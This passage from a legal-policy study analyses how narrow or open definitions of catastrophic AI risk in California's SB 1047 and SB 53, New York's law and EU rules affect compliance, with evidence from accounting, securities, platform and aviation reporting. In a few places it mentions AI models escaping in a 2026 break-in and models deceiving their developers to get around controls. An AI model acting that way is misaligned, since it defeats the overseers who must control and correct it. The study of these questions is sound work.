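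McCarl (2014) reports that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even those with criminal penalties. Sohoni traces this leniency to the 1930s and 1940s, when the Supreme Court began to defer to legislatures on economic policy, but sees signs that the leniency is weakening as federal law becomes more complex. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises the *Hoffman Estates* approach for relying on "blunt categorizations".

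A challenger's best precedent is *Johnson v. United States*, a criminal case. The Court struck down a clause that increased some offenders' sentences if they had earlier convictions for conduct presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury to others. SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" is worded similarly, but two differences weaken the comparison. The *Johnson* clause affected prison terms, and it made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime instead of looking at what the offender had done, whereas a court applying SB 53 would examine a particular model and developer. Still, the majority in *Johnson* denied that a vague provision is constitutional merely because it clearly covers some conduct, which makes the reasoning that defeated Flipside less secure.

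AI companies may have a better argument about speech, because SB 53's publication duty and its ban on misleading statements both regulate what companies say. A company could therefore ask for the stricter test. The Court has warned that ambiguous laws make people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", which is a serious problem if they avoid lawful speech. But a legislature may want that caution if the law covers the release of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

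European courts apply a related principle, legal certainty, which requires EU law to be clear enough for people to know their obligations and foresee the consequences of their conduct. The courts apply it more strictly when a law imposes penalties, but they accept general terms that guidance and later cases can clarify, and they expect professionals to take legal advice. They are therefore unlikely to annul the definition of systemic risk just because it is open.

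The principle could matter more when the Commission tries to impose a fine. A provider that failed to assess a risk mentioned in neither the Code of Practice nor official guidance could argue that it could not have foreseen the penalty. This gives the Commission a reason to issue guidance before it fines anyone. But both doctrines permit a good deal of uncertainty, so a definition can survive a court challenge and still leave companies unsure what it covers.

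### Predictions

If these theories are right, a definition's precision should affect how clear a legal duty is more than its breadth does. Two lawyers who independently classify the same 20 incidents should agree more often about a broad but exact trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, than about SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. If they agree more often about SB 53's definition, narrowness probably contributes more to clarity than these theories predict.

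A closed list should lead companies to test for the listed dangers and little else. An open definition should lead them to test more widely, but to do it well only if they expect a regulator to check. The EU provides a rough test of this prediction, because its definition of systemic risk stayed the same when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the prediction is right, companies should have assessed risks outside the Code's four mandatory ones more thoroughly since then. More capable models also appeared during those months, so the best comparison would be a risk that did not obviously grow with them, such as discrimination in hiring.

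Narrow definitions should lead to few lawsuits under the AI laws themselves, but to more under general laws when a serious harm falls outside the definition. Open definitions should lead to more disputes about meaning, at least until courts and regulators clarify the terms. Companies that challenge civil AI laws for vagueness will probably lose most of the time, with their best chances in cases about speech.

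Evasion should be most visible just below thresholds for things companies control, such as computing power and revenue, rather than around casualty figures. Under open terms, companies are likely to argue after the fact about cause, foreseeability or what counted as "appropriate". SB 53 covers too few companies to show reliably whether they cluster below a threshold. Accounting and securities law offer a better test, because thousands of companies have faced similar choices under them.

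## What the legislative record shows about narrowing

Legal theory suggests that companies ask for clear rules when they expect enforcement. Trade groups and AI companies did ask California legislators for clearer definitions of AI harm in 2024 and 2025, but many of their proposed changes would also have narrowed the definitions. Committee analyses, letters and amendments show who asked for what and which requests succeeded. Several amendments widened one element of a definition while narrowing another, and few drafts only became narrower. Legislators usually made larger concessions on duties and penalties at the same time.

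### Ruling out hazards

SB 1047 originally relied on the term "hazardous capability". In the March 2024 text, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The listed harms were close to those in the later definition of critical harm. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether the developer could reasonably rule out that the model would have such a capability or come close to having one.

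A coalition of trade associations objected that developers could not rule out hazards before training a model, because they could not yet test it. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer that could not rule out hazards could still train the model if it adopted safeguards, such as the ability to shut the model down, and no unreasonable risk remained. But the committee expected most developers to be unable to rule out hazards before training, so a test meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones would have put most models in the dangerous group.

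Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to write "speculative fiction" and guard against "every conceivable harm". This was exaggerated, because the harms had to involve mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparable. The complaint had more merit where other people modified a model, because the definition included dangers that appeared only after outside experts had altered it.

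The committee rejected the claim that the dangers were imaginary, but it agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague". It noted that reasonableness appeared in many of the bill's definitions and standards, and it wanted concrete benchmarks that developers could follow and prosecutors could enforce.

The $500 million threshold was the exact part of the definition, but even it drew a complaint about uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wrote that the threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A test might show that a model can break into a power company's network, but the damage would depend on which company the attacker chose and how quickly its engineers responded. The institute wanted to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, which would have made the definition easier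 to test but much broader, and legislators kept the figure.

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cut some of the language that industry had attacked, which made the bill broader. By then, a developer that could rule out hazards qualified for a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce repeated the objection about testing a model that didn't yet exist. The committee quoted the objection and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to follow the safety requirements.

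The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and deleted the condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. It worried that, under this condition, the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because the robot's maker could have stabbed them just as easily. The new text excluded only harm from publicly accessible information. It also covered cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties, even if they did not cause $500 million in damage.

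The committee narrowed one pathway by requiring that an autonomous model's conduct amount to a serious or violent felony, but the final bill widened it again. The committee also clarified the ban on releasing dangerous models. The earlier text required developers to "refrain from" release, which arguably meant they only had to try to avoid it.

### Reasonable care and the August amendments

Industry also objected to open-ended standards such as "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk". Defenders of the bill replied that developers already had to meet a similar standard. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, with no exception for AI companies.

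Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, moved the text closer to that duty in August 2024. Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" because it is the most common standard in tort law. The change also made the duty easier to meet, because a developer that took every sensible precaution would have complied even if it couldn't give assurance about the result.

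Courts know how to apply reasonable care, as the defenders said, but a negligence case usually starts with an injury, and the court can examine how it happened. SB 1047 would also have applied the standard to catastrophes that had not happened, in a field with few settled practices. Anthropic (2024) made this point in a July letter to the legislature. Its executives had spent months writing the company's safety policy, yet applying it to a first product launch "uncovered many ambiguities".

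Anthropic proposed to limit enforcement before a catastrophe mainly to honesty and transparency. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the company's safety plan would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care. The proposal fits Kaplow's theory fairly well, since it uses an open standard for an event that may never occur. However, unless the risk was imminent, a company could publish a poor plan and face no penalty until people had died.

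Wiener accepted part of the proposal. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the amended bill limited the Attorney General's civil actions mainly to violations that caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. This limit applied to penalties, and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to stop or correct a violation, before anyone was hurt. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called this remaining power "a vector for overreach". Calvin answered that courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

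The amendment narrowed the stage element for penalties, but the harm required was much smaller than a critical harm. If a developer skipped a required safeguard and one person died as a result, the state could have sought a penalty.

Other August changes narrowed the definition of critical harm itself. Under the new causal test, the developer had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker modified a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, the original developer would not be liable.

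Narrowing the exclusion for public information broadened the definition. The exclusion now covered only information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, so it would not apply to a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. The new test was also hard to apply, because an ordinary person can download a virology thesis in a minute but may not know that it exists or understand it.

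### Why the veto came anyway

Anthropic wrote in August that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain of this. Wiener told TechCrunch he believed the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

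Many opponents did not change their position. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. A tighter definition of critical harm would not have answered the Chamber's or the firm's objections.

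In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom criticized the bill's focus on the most expensive models, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties. This suggests that the focus on large developers was not his decisive objection to SB 1047.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies noticed the inconsistency and quoted Newsom's SB 1047 veto message against SB 53 in July 2025. In September they added that the experts Newsom appointed after the veto had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom signed the bill anyway. A more likely reason for the different outcomes is that SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, independent audits and a shutdown capability, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own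 plans. This is an inference, since Newsom may also have changed his mind after the experts reported.

### SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53 changed considerably in its last two months before the legislature. The table compares the September text with the July text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it before adding its own amendments. The last three rows concern critical safety incidents, which developers must report.

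| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | Wider |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Probably narrower |
| Events counted together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | Narrower |
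| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Mostly narrower |
| Exclusions | None listed | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; lost equity value | Narrower |
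| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Narrower |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Narrower |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Reportable unless a test was designed to produce the behaviour | Reportable only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Narrower |

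The July text defined "dangerous capability" separately and used it in the definition of catastrophic risk. The September text put the pathways directly into that definition. The new wording of the pathways narrowed the bill. Moving them made the bill easier to read but need not have changed what it covered.

The September definition is narrower than the July one, even though it halves the casualty threshold. The lower threshold adds only events with 51 to 100 casualties, and only when they occur through a listed pathway. Removing "assist" excludes every cyberattack in which people used a model for help, however much damage it did, unless another pathway applies. For example, the July text would have covered a criminal gang that used a model for expert advice and caused $5 billion in damage.

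The earlier wording on loss of control had no minimum for financial damage, so OpenAI might have had to report the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in if the models' escape counted as a loss of control and cost anyone even a few thousand dollars. Under the September wording, financial damage from a loss of control isn't enough to require a report.

### Which requests succeeded

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the amendments to SB 53 were meant "to address opposition concerns". Many of the amendments closely match a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. The coalition called the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and dangerous capabilities "vague and contradictory". It argued that the three terms overlapped, and that the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted "single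 incident" and greatly expanded the bill's scope.

The coalition suggested excluding blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, nonmaterial contributions and cyber threats from the definition. The September text adopted three of the six exclusions, covering lawful federal activity, public information and nonmaterial contributions. It partly adopted a fourth by limiting the cyberattacks in the definition to those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Extortion and theft by false pretense stayed in the definition.

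Some of these requests had little to do with vagueness. Courts have long dealt with blackmail and theft by deception, so excluding those crimes would have narrowed the definition without making it much clearer. The phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which also drew a complaint, was broad, but it would have avoided the dispute over whether attacks on 12 cities are one incident or 12. Legislators made the definition narrower and less clear by removing the phrase.

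Chamber of Progress also called the July definition vague, but some of the wording it criticised in its letter was not in the bill. The phrase "materially likely" does not appear in the definition that the committee set out, and the $100 million threshold for computing costs belonged to SB 1047. The letter is good evidence that the group opposed the bill, but these errors make it a poor guide to how a careful company would have read the bill.

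Anthropic had made similar requests a year earlier. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to remove a "vague catch-all" from SB 1047's definition, exclude authorised military and intelligence operations, and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. Legislators made none of these changes to SB 1047. By July 2025, SB 53 had no catch-all and a 15-day deadline, and legislators added the exclusion for lawful federal activity in September. This doesn't prove Anthropic caused the changes, since other groups also wanted some of them.

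No one whose letter the committee quoted asked for a lower casualty threshold, and the committee's list of amendments does not mention the change. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower pathways, but the committee gave no reason for it.

### New York adopts California's text

In the amendments of March 2026, New York's legislature replaced its whole definition with text based on California's, rather than narrowing its own wording clause by clause.

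The most important provision lost was a ban, in the text that the legislature passed in June 2025, on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose tests showed that a model gave criminals a 5 percent chance each year of carrying out a chemical attack that would kill 500 people. Under that text, the state could have argued that releasing the model was illegal. The 2026 act requires the developer to assess, disclose and manage the risk and to follow its own framework, but it contains no general ban on releasing such a model.

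New York's maximum penalties also fell by 90 percent, from the $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones that the California committee listed in its September comparison of the two states' bills. But New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and added a rule-making office.

The new definition did not require any of these changes. New York could have adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk" and still prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable level of that risk. The new definition was even broader in some respects. Developers gained far more from the repeal of the ban and the lower penalties than from any narrowing of the definition.

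Newsom vetoed a bill with a release ban and later signed one without it, while Hochul signed New York's bill and then approved amendments that removed the ban. New York's final wording shows what legislators gave up, but not which concession mattered most to Hochul. A wish for matching laws in California and New York might explain the new definition and the removal of the ban equally well.

### Did narrowing buy passage?

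The timing makes the claim plausible. SB 53 became law with a closed list of harms after SB 1047, which had an open-ended list, failed. New York's act reached its final form only after the state adopted California's definition.

The definitions were a small part of what legislators changed in SB 53. The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways in which they had narrowed the bill since July, and only three concern the harm definitions, exclusions or reportable incidents. Legislators also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They cut the maximum penalty for one violation from $10 million to $1 million, whichever definition applied. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the Attorney General's power to update which developers the bill covered.

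SB 53 had also passed the Assembly privacy committee 10–0 in July with the broader definition. Those ten legislators did not need the September wording to support the bill, although the governor or other legislators may have needed it.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that changed its position. Its July 2024 letter listed the changes to "critical harms" among its "minor changes" and was content to keep the thresholds of mass casualties and $500 million. Its main demand was to limit enforcement before harm occurred. When it supported SB 53 in September 2025, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Both times, it cared more about what companies would have to do than about which catastrophes the law would cover.

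The best evidence that narrowing had some political value is that it seems to have settled one of the trade groups' objections, though it did not win their support. In their September letter, as the committee quoted it, the groups no longer called the definition of catastrophic risk vague or asked for further exclusions from it. They objected that a whistleblower's claim of "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk would be subjective. They also still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, because of its focus on developer size, its treatment of modified models, its penalties and several other provisions.

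The narrower definition might still have made the opposition less intense, or made it easier for Newsom to sign. Nobody can separate its effect from that of the smaller fines and the lack of audit requirements, because legislators made all these changes together. A fairer test would need a bill in which only the definition changed between two votes, and neither state has had one.

Predictions about effects are even harder to check. Chamber of Progress warned in July 2025 that uncertainty could drive AI development out of California, but the July text never took effect, so no company had to comply with it. A trade group that wants a weaker bill also has reason to exaggerate a definition's ambiguity, and a sponsor has reason to play it down.

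Statements against a party's own interest deserve more weight. Anthropic, which would have been subject to SB 1047, said in its August letter that the amended bill's compliance burden was "likely" feasible for companies like itself, even with the catch-all still in the definition. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but warned that developers would struggle to test for the $500 million threshold. These statements suggest that a company could comply with a definition that had some open wording, and that an exact figure could still leave it unsure what its tests had to show.

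## Evidence from accounting, securities, platform and aviation rules

Trade groups warned in 2025 that SB 53's definitions were too vague to follow, but companies have had less than a year to find out whether they are. Accountants, listed companies, online platforms and aircraft operators have more experience with both exact and open wording. Their experience supports the prediction that people arrange their conduct around exact lines, but it offers much less support for the idea that exact wording makes people agree.

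In accounting, a "standard" is any official requirement, however exact, so researchers in that field compare precise standards with less precise ones.

### Deals built around a precise rule

Companies sometimes "manage" earnings by choosing transactions or accounting treatments that produce the profit figure they want. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to recall clients they believed had tried this. The auditors described 515 attempts.

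The researchers classed a standard as precise if it used a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or prohibited the treatment. They classed an attempt as structured if the client had changed the timing or nature of a contract, transaction or activity rather than making a convenient estimate. The table shows how often auditors made the client correct its accounts, using figures reprinted in Nelson's (2002) review of the field, *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*.

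| | Client did not structure the deal | Client structured the deal | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

A precise standard helped whichever side it favoured. Clients who had not structured a deal around the rule often seemed unaware of it, and the auditor could simply cite it. If a client had met the exact criteria, auditors were usually reluctant to argue that the deal's substance mattered more than its form, even when the standard warned that the criteria didn't apply in all circumstances.

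Structuring was also more common under precise standards, at 23 percent of attempts compared with 7 percent. Precise standards still did better overall because most clients hadn't structured anything. That average may be misleading for AI laws, because the few companies that SB 53 covers have large legal departments and probably know about the rule. The 15 percent figure may therefore be more relevant.

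The survey is limited because the auditors all worked for one firm, relied on memory, and could describe only the attempts they had noticed. But companies' accounts show similar behaviour. When an American standard moved certain leases onto the balance sheet as debt, companies that had relied heavily on those leases switched to leases that stayed off it. In 2003 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recommended avoiding percentage tests in new standards. The trade magazine CFO reported that they did so because such tests let "financial engineers" comply technically while evading the standard's intent.

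### Finance chiefs and the 75 percent lease

The lease rule is a convenient test of precision because it had two versions. Under the American version, a company had to treat a lease as debt if it lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's expected useful life. The international version set the threshold at "the major part" of that life. For a machine expected to last ten years, the American threshold would cover an eight-year lease but not a seven-year one.

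*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers (CFOs) classified a lease under a more precise or a less precise standard. Under the less precise standard, the CFOs were less likely to choose the flattering treatment and agreed with each other more. One possible explanation is that most CFOs were cautious when they had no exact line to rely on, whereas only some used the line when there was one. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, made the flattering treatment less likely under the precise standard.

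In UDaily's *Helping prevent the next Enron*, Tsakumis explained that the CFOs worried more about the costs regulators and lawsuits might impose when the standard was less precise. Vague wording therefore seems to have worked by making the CFOs more worried about enforcement, as the model of uncertain penalties predicts when a company expects the state to act.

A later experiment suggests that this effect is fragile. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues gave a similar lease case to 135 people who prepare company accounts, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh. They averaged 18 years' experience, and more than half were CFOs. The fictitious company was just short of analysts' profit forecast and would reach it by keeping the lease off its balance sheet. Some participants were told that executives could sell their shares at any time,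 and others that executives had to hold them for at least five years.

Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely keep the lease off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely record it as debt). When executives could sell their shares immediately, the less precise standard produced more cautious reporting than the precise one, as in the earlier study. When executives had to hold their shares, the precise standard produced the more cautious reporting. The average rating under the less precise standard fell from 6.9 to 5.1, while the rating under the precise standard rose by 0.8, a change small enough to be due to chance.

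Hunter and colleagues argue that people with long-term incentives worry less about immediate scrutiny and feel freer to use the flexibility of vague wording. Their follow-up questions only partly support this. Concern about the economic substance of the lease helped explain the decisions, but fear of being second-guessed by regulators did not.

Participants also disagreed about what "the major part" meant. Of the 67 who applied that wording, only 26 put the minimum between 70 and 80 percent, and the average was about 63 percent. People can therefore reach similar decisions under an open term without agreeing on its meaning. A regulator would discover the disagreement only when a case came out differently under different readings.

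Other experiments give mixed results. *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* (2009), a study of 114 auditors, found them more willing to let clients manage earnings under rules-based standards. In most of the older experiments in Nelson's review, however, auditors were more likely to accept a client's aggressive accounting when the standard was vague. In one, audit partners were more willing to allow a treatment that raised income if it was arguable under the standard than if the standard clearly ruled it out. In most of those studies, the auditor had reasons to please the client. Other studies found that auditors became more conservative when they feared a lawsuit.

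Nelson concludes that regulators are most likely to get accurate or conservative reporting if they combine vigorous enforcement with wording too loose to offer a safe harbour. Loose wording without vigorous enforcement could easily make reporting worse.

### Exact lines and doubtful evidence

A sharp threshold doesn't help much if people can argue about the facts it applies to. In an experiment that Nelson describes, professional tax preparers who faced a stricter standard read the evidence more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive. In a simpler experiment that Hunter and colleagues describe, participants classified an ambiguous picture as a duck or a rabbit, and earned more for choosing the rabbit. Precise and loose guidelines gave similar results when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was unclear, more people chose the profitable answer under the precise guidelines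 than under the loose ones.

SB 53's exact $1 billion threshold has the same weakness, because it applies to foreseeable damage. Replacing "foreseeable" with a numerical probability might not fix this. Nelson reports that experienced auditors differed widely over what "probable" meant, but that studies comparing numerical probabilities with phrases found no consistent advantage for numbers.

Compliance also depends on what other people are doing. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared rules and standards in two experimental studies. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. Their effects differed when participants had that information, and a norm of noncompliance had much more influence than a norm of compliance. The second study found a similar interaction between ambiguity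 and self-interest.

These findings could matter a good deal in an industry with five to eight large developers, each of which can read the others' frameworks. If one developer defends a doubtful release by calling its own framework ambiguous and faces no consequences, the others learn that their frameworks may not bind them much either. A single case would probably have less effect in an industry with thousands of companies.

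The accounting results may not apply well to AI rules in other respects. Two companies can easily shorten a lease by a year, but AI developers control only some of the facts that determine whether SB 53's definition applies. The 62 percent correction rate also depended on somebody being there to object. Listed companies have an outside auditor who examines their accounts every year, while only Illinois will require large AI developers to have one.

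### "Material" cyber incidents

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents has an open-ended trigger. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. It does so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports, and can use Item 8.01 for voluntary disclosures.

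At first many companies filed under the mandatory item, Item 1.05, without saying that the incident had a material impact. Of the 26 companies that had used it by early 2025, only seven identified such an impact in their first filing, and two more did so in later amendments, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). Some of the other 17 had presumably filed as a precaution, since they could be penalized for disclosing late, while an unnecessary disclosure would mainly embarrass them. Others may still have been investigating.

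This made the mandatory filings less informative, because investors could not tell from the heading whether the company thought the event was serious. In May 2024 the SEC issued guidance that Item 1.05 was only for incidents that companies had found to be material. Companies quickly changed how they filed. Debevoise counted six companies that disclosed incidents under the voluntary item in 2024 before the guidance and 28 after it. Five of the seven initial filings that identified a material impact also came after the guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found 26 companies using the voluntary item and 15 using the mandatory one in the period from April 2024.

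The guidance clarified which heading to use but left each company to judge materiality. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under the mandatory item and 50 under the voluntary one, according to an updated Debevoise count reported by ComplianceHub (2026). Most of the companies that first reported voluntarily never later found the incident material. Since 2024, the SEC has mostly applied pressure in other ways. Morrison Foerster cites enforcement actions, public statements and a dedicated cyber unit.

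The total, about one mandatory filer a month, is low for a rule that covers thousands of companies. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings in the first year than one might have expected given the rise in ransomware and other attacks, and said that companies gave only the bare minimum of detail. The low number could mean that most attacks do little damage to large companies, or that companies are judging serious attacks immaterial. Readers can't tell which from the filings, because an incident that a company has judged immaterial may never become public.

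The deadline adds to the problem because the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the attack. The company is supposed to decide promptly, but it has some control over when the period begins. Developers have less control under Illinois's AI law because its 72 hours don't depend on a formal decision by the developer.

Frontier developers would probably find an open trigger harder to apply than listed companies do. Courts have spent decades defining what is "material" to investors, and a company can look at its revenue, customers and share price to judge it. Nobody has comparable experience with a material risk of catastrophe. Listed companies also disclose to investors, who can sue if a disclosure is misleading, while developers send their incident reports to state agencies.

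There would also be far fewer reports. Suppose the securities rule covers 5,000 companies. At the rate so far, eight companies would together make a mandatory filing about once every 50 years. AI developers may have incidents far more often than an average listed company, but a regulator that received two or three reports a year could not learn much from the totals. It might learn more by asking each developer about the events it decided not to report.

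### Three rounds of systemic-risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to testing a broad duty to assess risk. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and to reduce them. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), a summary from Poland's communications regulator, describes risks ranging from illegal content and dangerous products to harm to children. The DSA's systemic risks also include effects on fundamental rights and elections. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly.

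The duty has produced a lot of documentation. Nineteen services published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. The European legal advocacy group ECNL (2026) found that each assessment it reviewed was more than 100 pages long. At that length, 19 services would write about 2,000 pages a year.

Outside reviewers learned little from these reports. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, found that in the first round companies largely neglected how platform design contributes to risk and gave few specifics about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. ECNL examined whether companies answered central questions about harm to fundamental rights in three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025. It found that the second and third rounds were better organised and easier to read, but saw no meaningful improvement in their content. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three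 years of risk assessments* (2026), ECNL concluded that the assessments in their current form were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

The reports on elections had similar problems. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which compared two rounds, called for indicators that would let outsiders verify whether a platform's measures worked, and asked European regulators for clearer benchmarks. Readers cannot assess a platform's claim that "we reduced election misinformation" unless the platform also gives a starting figure and a method of counting.

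These groups campaign for stronger platform regulation, so they were likely to criticize the reports. But their main complaint, that the reports lack metrics and methods, is specific and easy to check. It also matches the prediction that companies will address an open definition superficially unless they expect a regulator to look closely.

Regulators were slow to help. The national authorities, through the European Board for Digital Services, published their first overview of systemic risks in November 2025, after platforms had completed three rounds of risk assessments. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), an academic critique, argues that the Board still needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on independent research. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, announced in *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report*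 (2026) that the Board had adopted a second report on 1 July 2026.

Open wording also leaves companies free to change how they describe a risk. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* found that American platforms had changed how they framed hate speech and misinformation in their 2025 reports, amid political friction between Brussels and Washington. Such changes make one year's report harder to compare with the next, though they don't prove that a platform changed its conduct or evaded the law. A duty with fixed categories and measures would leave less room for them.

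The breadth of the definition was probably not the only reason the platforms' reports contained so little. The duty also lacked a required method, and adding one might have produced much better reports even under the broad definition. Narrowing the definition alone might have led to equally empty reports on fewer subjects. Outsiders also couldn't check the results because they had poor access to the platforms' data. The effects of the broad definition and the missing method are hard to separate because no comparable group of platforms worked under a narrower definition during those years.

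The platform rules cover a number of companies similar to the number of frontier developers, so they are a better comparison than the securities rule. The measurable capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice for AI address part of the problem, but outside the four mandatory risks, providers have much the same freedom that platforms had. AI models also change faster than platforms. A yearly assessment of a video platform may stay roughly accurate for months, but a developer that releases four major models a year could make its assessment obsolete before anyone reviews it.

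### Aviation's list of reportable events

American aviation law takes a different approach from both. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of certain listed incidents. The list in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, includes flight control malfunctions and a crew member too ill or injured to perform normal duties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also lists fires in flight, collisions in flight, and damage to property other than the aircraft estimated to exceed $25,000.

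Operators must report any one of these events, in most cases even if nobody is hurt, and they don't have to estimate how many people might have died. By contrast, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than a listed pathway, and its property threshold is 40,000 times the aviation figure.

People who use the aviation list seem to find it clear. Flying's *Is This Even Reportable?*, an article for pilots, says the rules "do a pretty good job" of explaining what needs a report, and that many events don't. Shackelford, a law firm, calls the definitions very specific and notes that they exclude minor bent metal and a typical gear-up landing (one with the wheels retracted). The list is broad enough to cover warning signs as well as disasters, but it leaves out many embarrassing and expensive mishaps.

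Clear definitions have not removed the incentive to avoid reporting. Shackelford advises pilots to check the definitions partly because an unnecessary report could draw unwanted attention to a mishap. That advice is lawful, but a pilot who wanted to avoid attention could also deliberately underestimate the damage to a fence, at $24,000, to stay below the reporting threshold. The firm's quick search found no penalties for failing to notify the NTSB, which might mean that operators comply or that the authorities seldom pursue those who don't. The number of reports wouldn't show which is true, because it depends on both how often aircraft fail and how honestly operators report.

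A list also needs updating, because even a clear one can omit events that investigators need to hear about promptly. The NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) amended the board's reporting requirements, adding six new types of incident by Holland & Knight's (2010) count. One was the failure of an internal turbine part that sends debris out of the engine other than through the exhaust. Operators already had to report engine failures to the Federal Aviation Administration, but the NTSB added its own requirement because investigators had lost critical evidence when notice came late.

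The NTSB could learn from that mistake because engines fail in recognisable ways and leave physical evidence. Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for investigators to find the same fault more than once. AI developers have had few serious incidents to learn from, and the next model may fail in a way that no earlier one could. Some failures may also be much harder to notice. A pilot can usually tell when the flight controls have stopped working, but a developer deceived by its own model may not know there is anything to report.

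These differences weaken the case for copying aviation's list, but not the case for using observable events as triggers. Engineers can often establish from logs within hours whether a trigger such as "the model gained access to an outside computer without permission" has been met, before anyone knows the extent of the damage. That wording would probably remain usable through several generations of models because it describes the event rather than the technique. A list of particular hacking methods might need changes every few months, but the NTSB went 15 years, from 1995 to 2010, without amending its definitions.

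## How definitions shape evaluations

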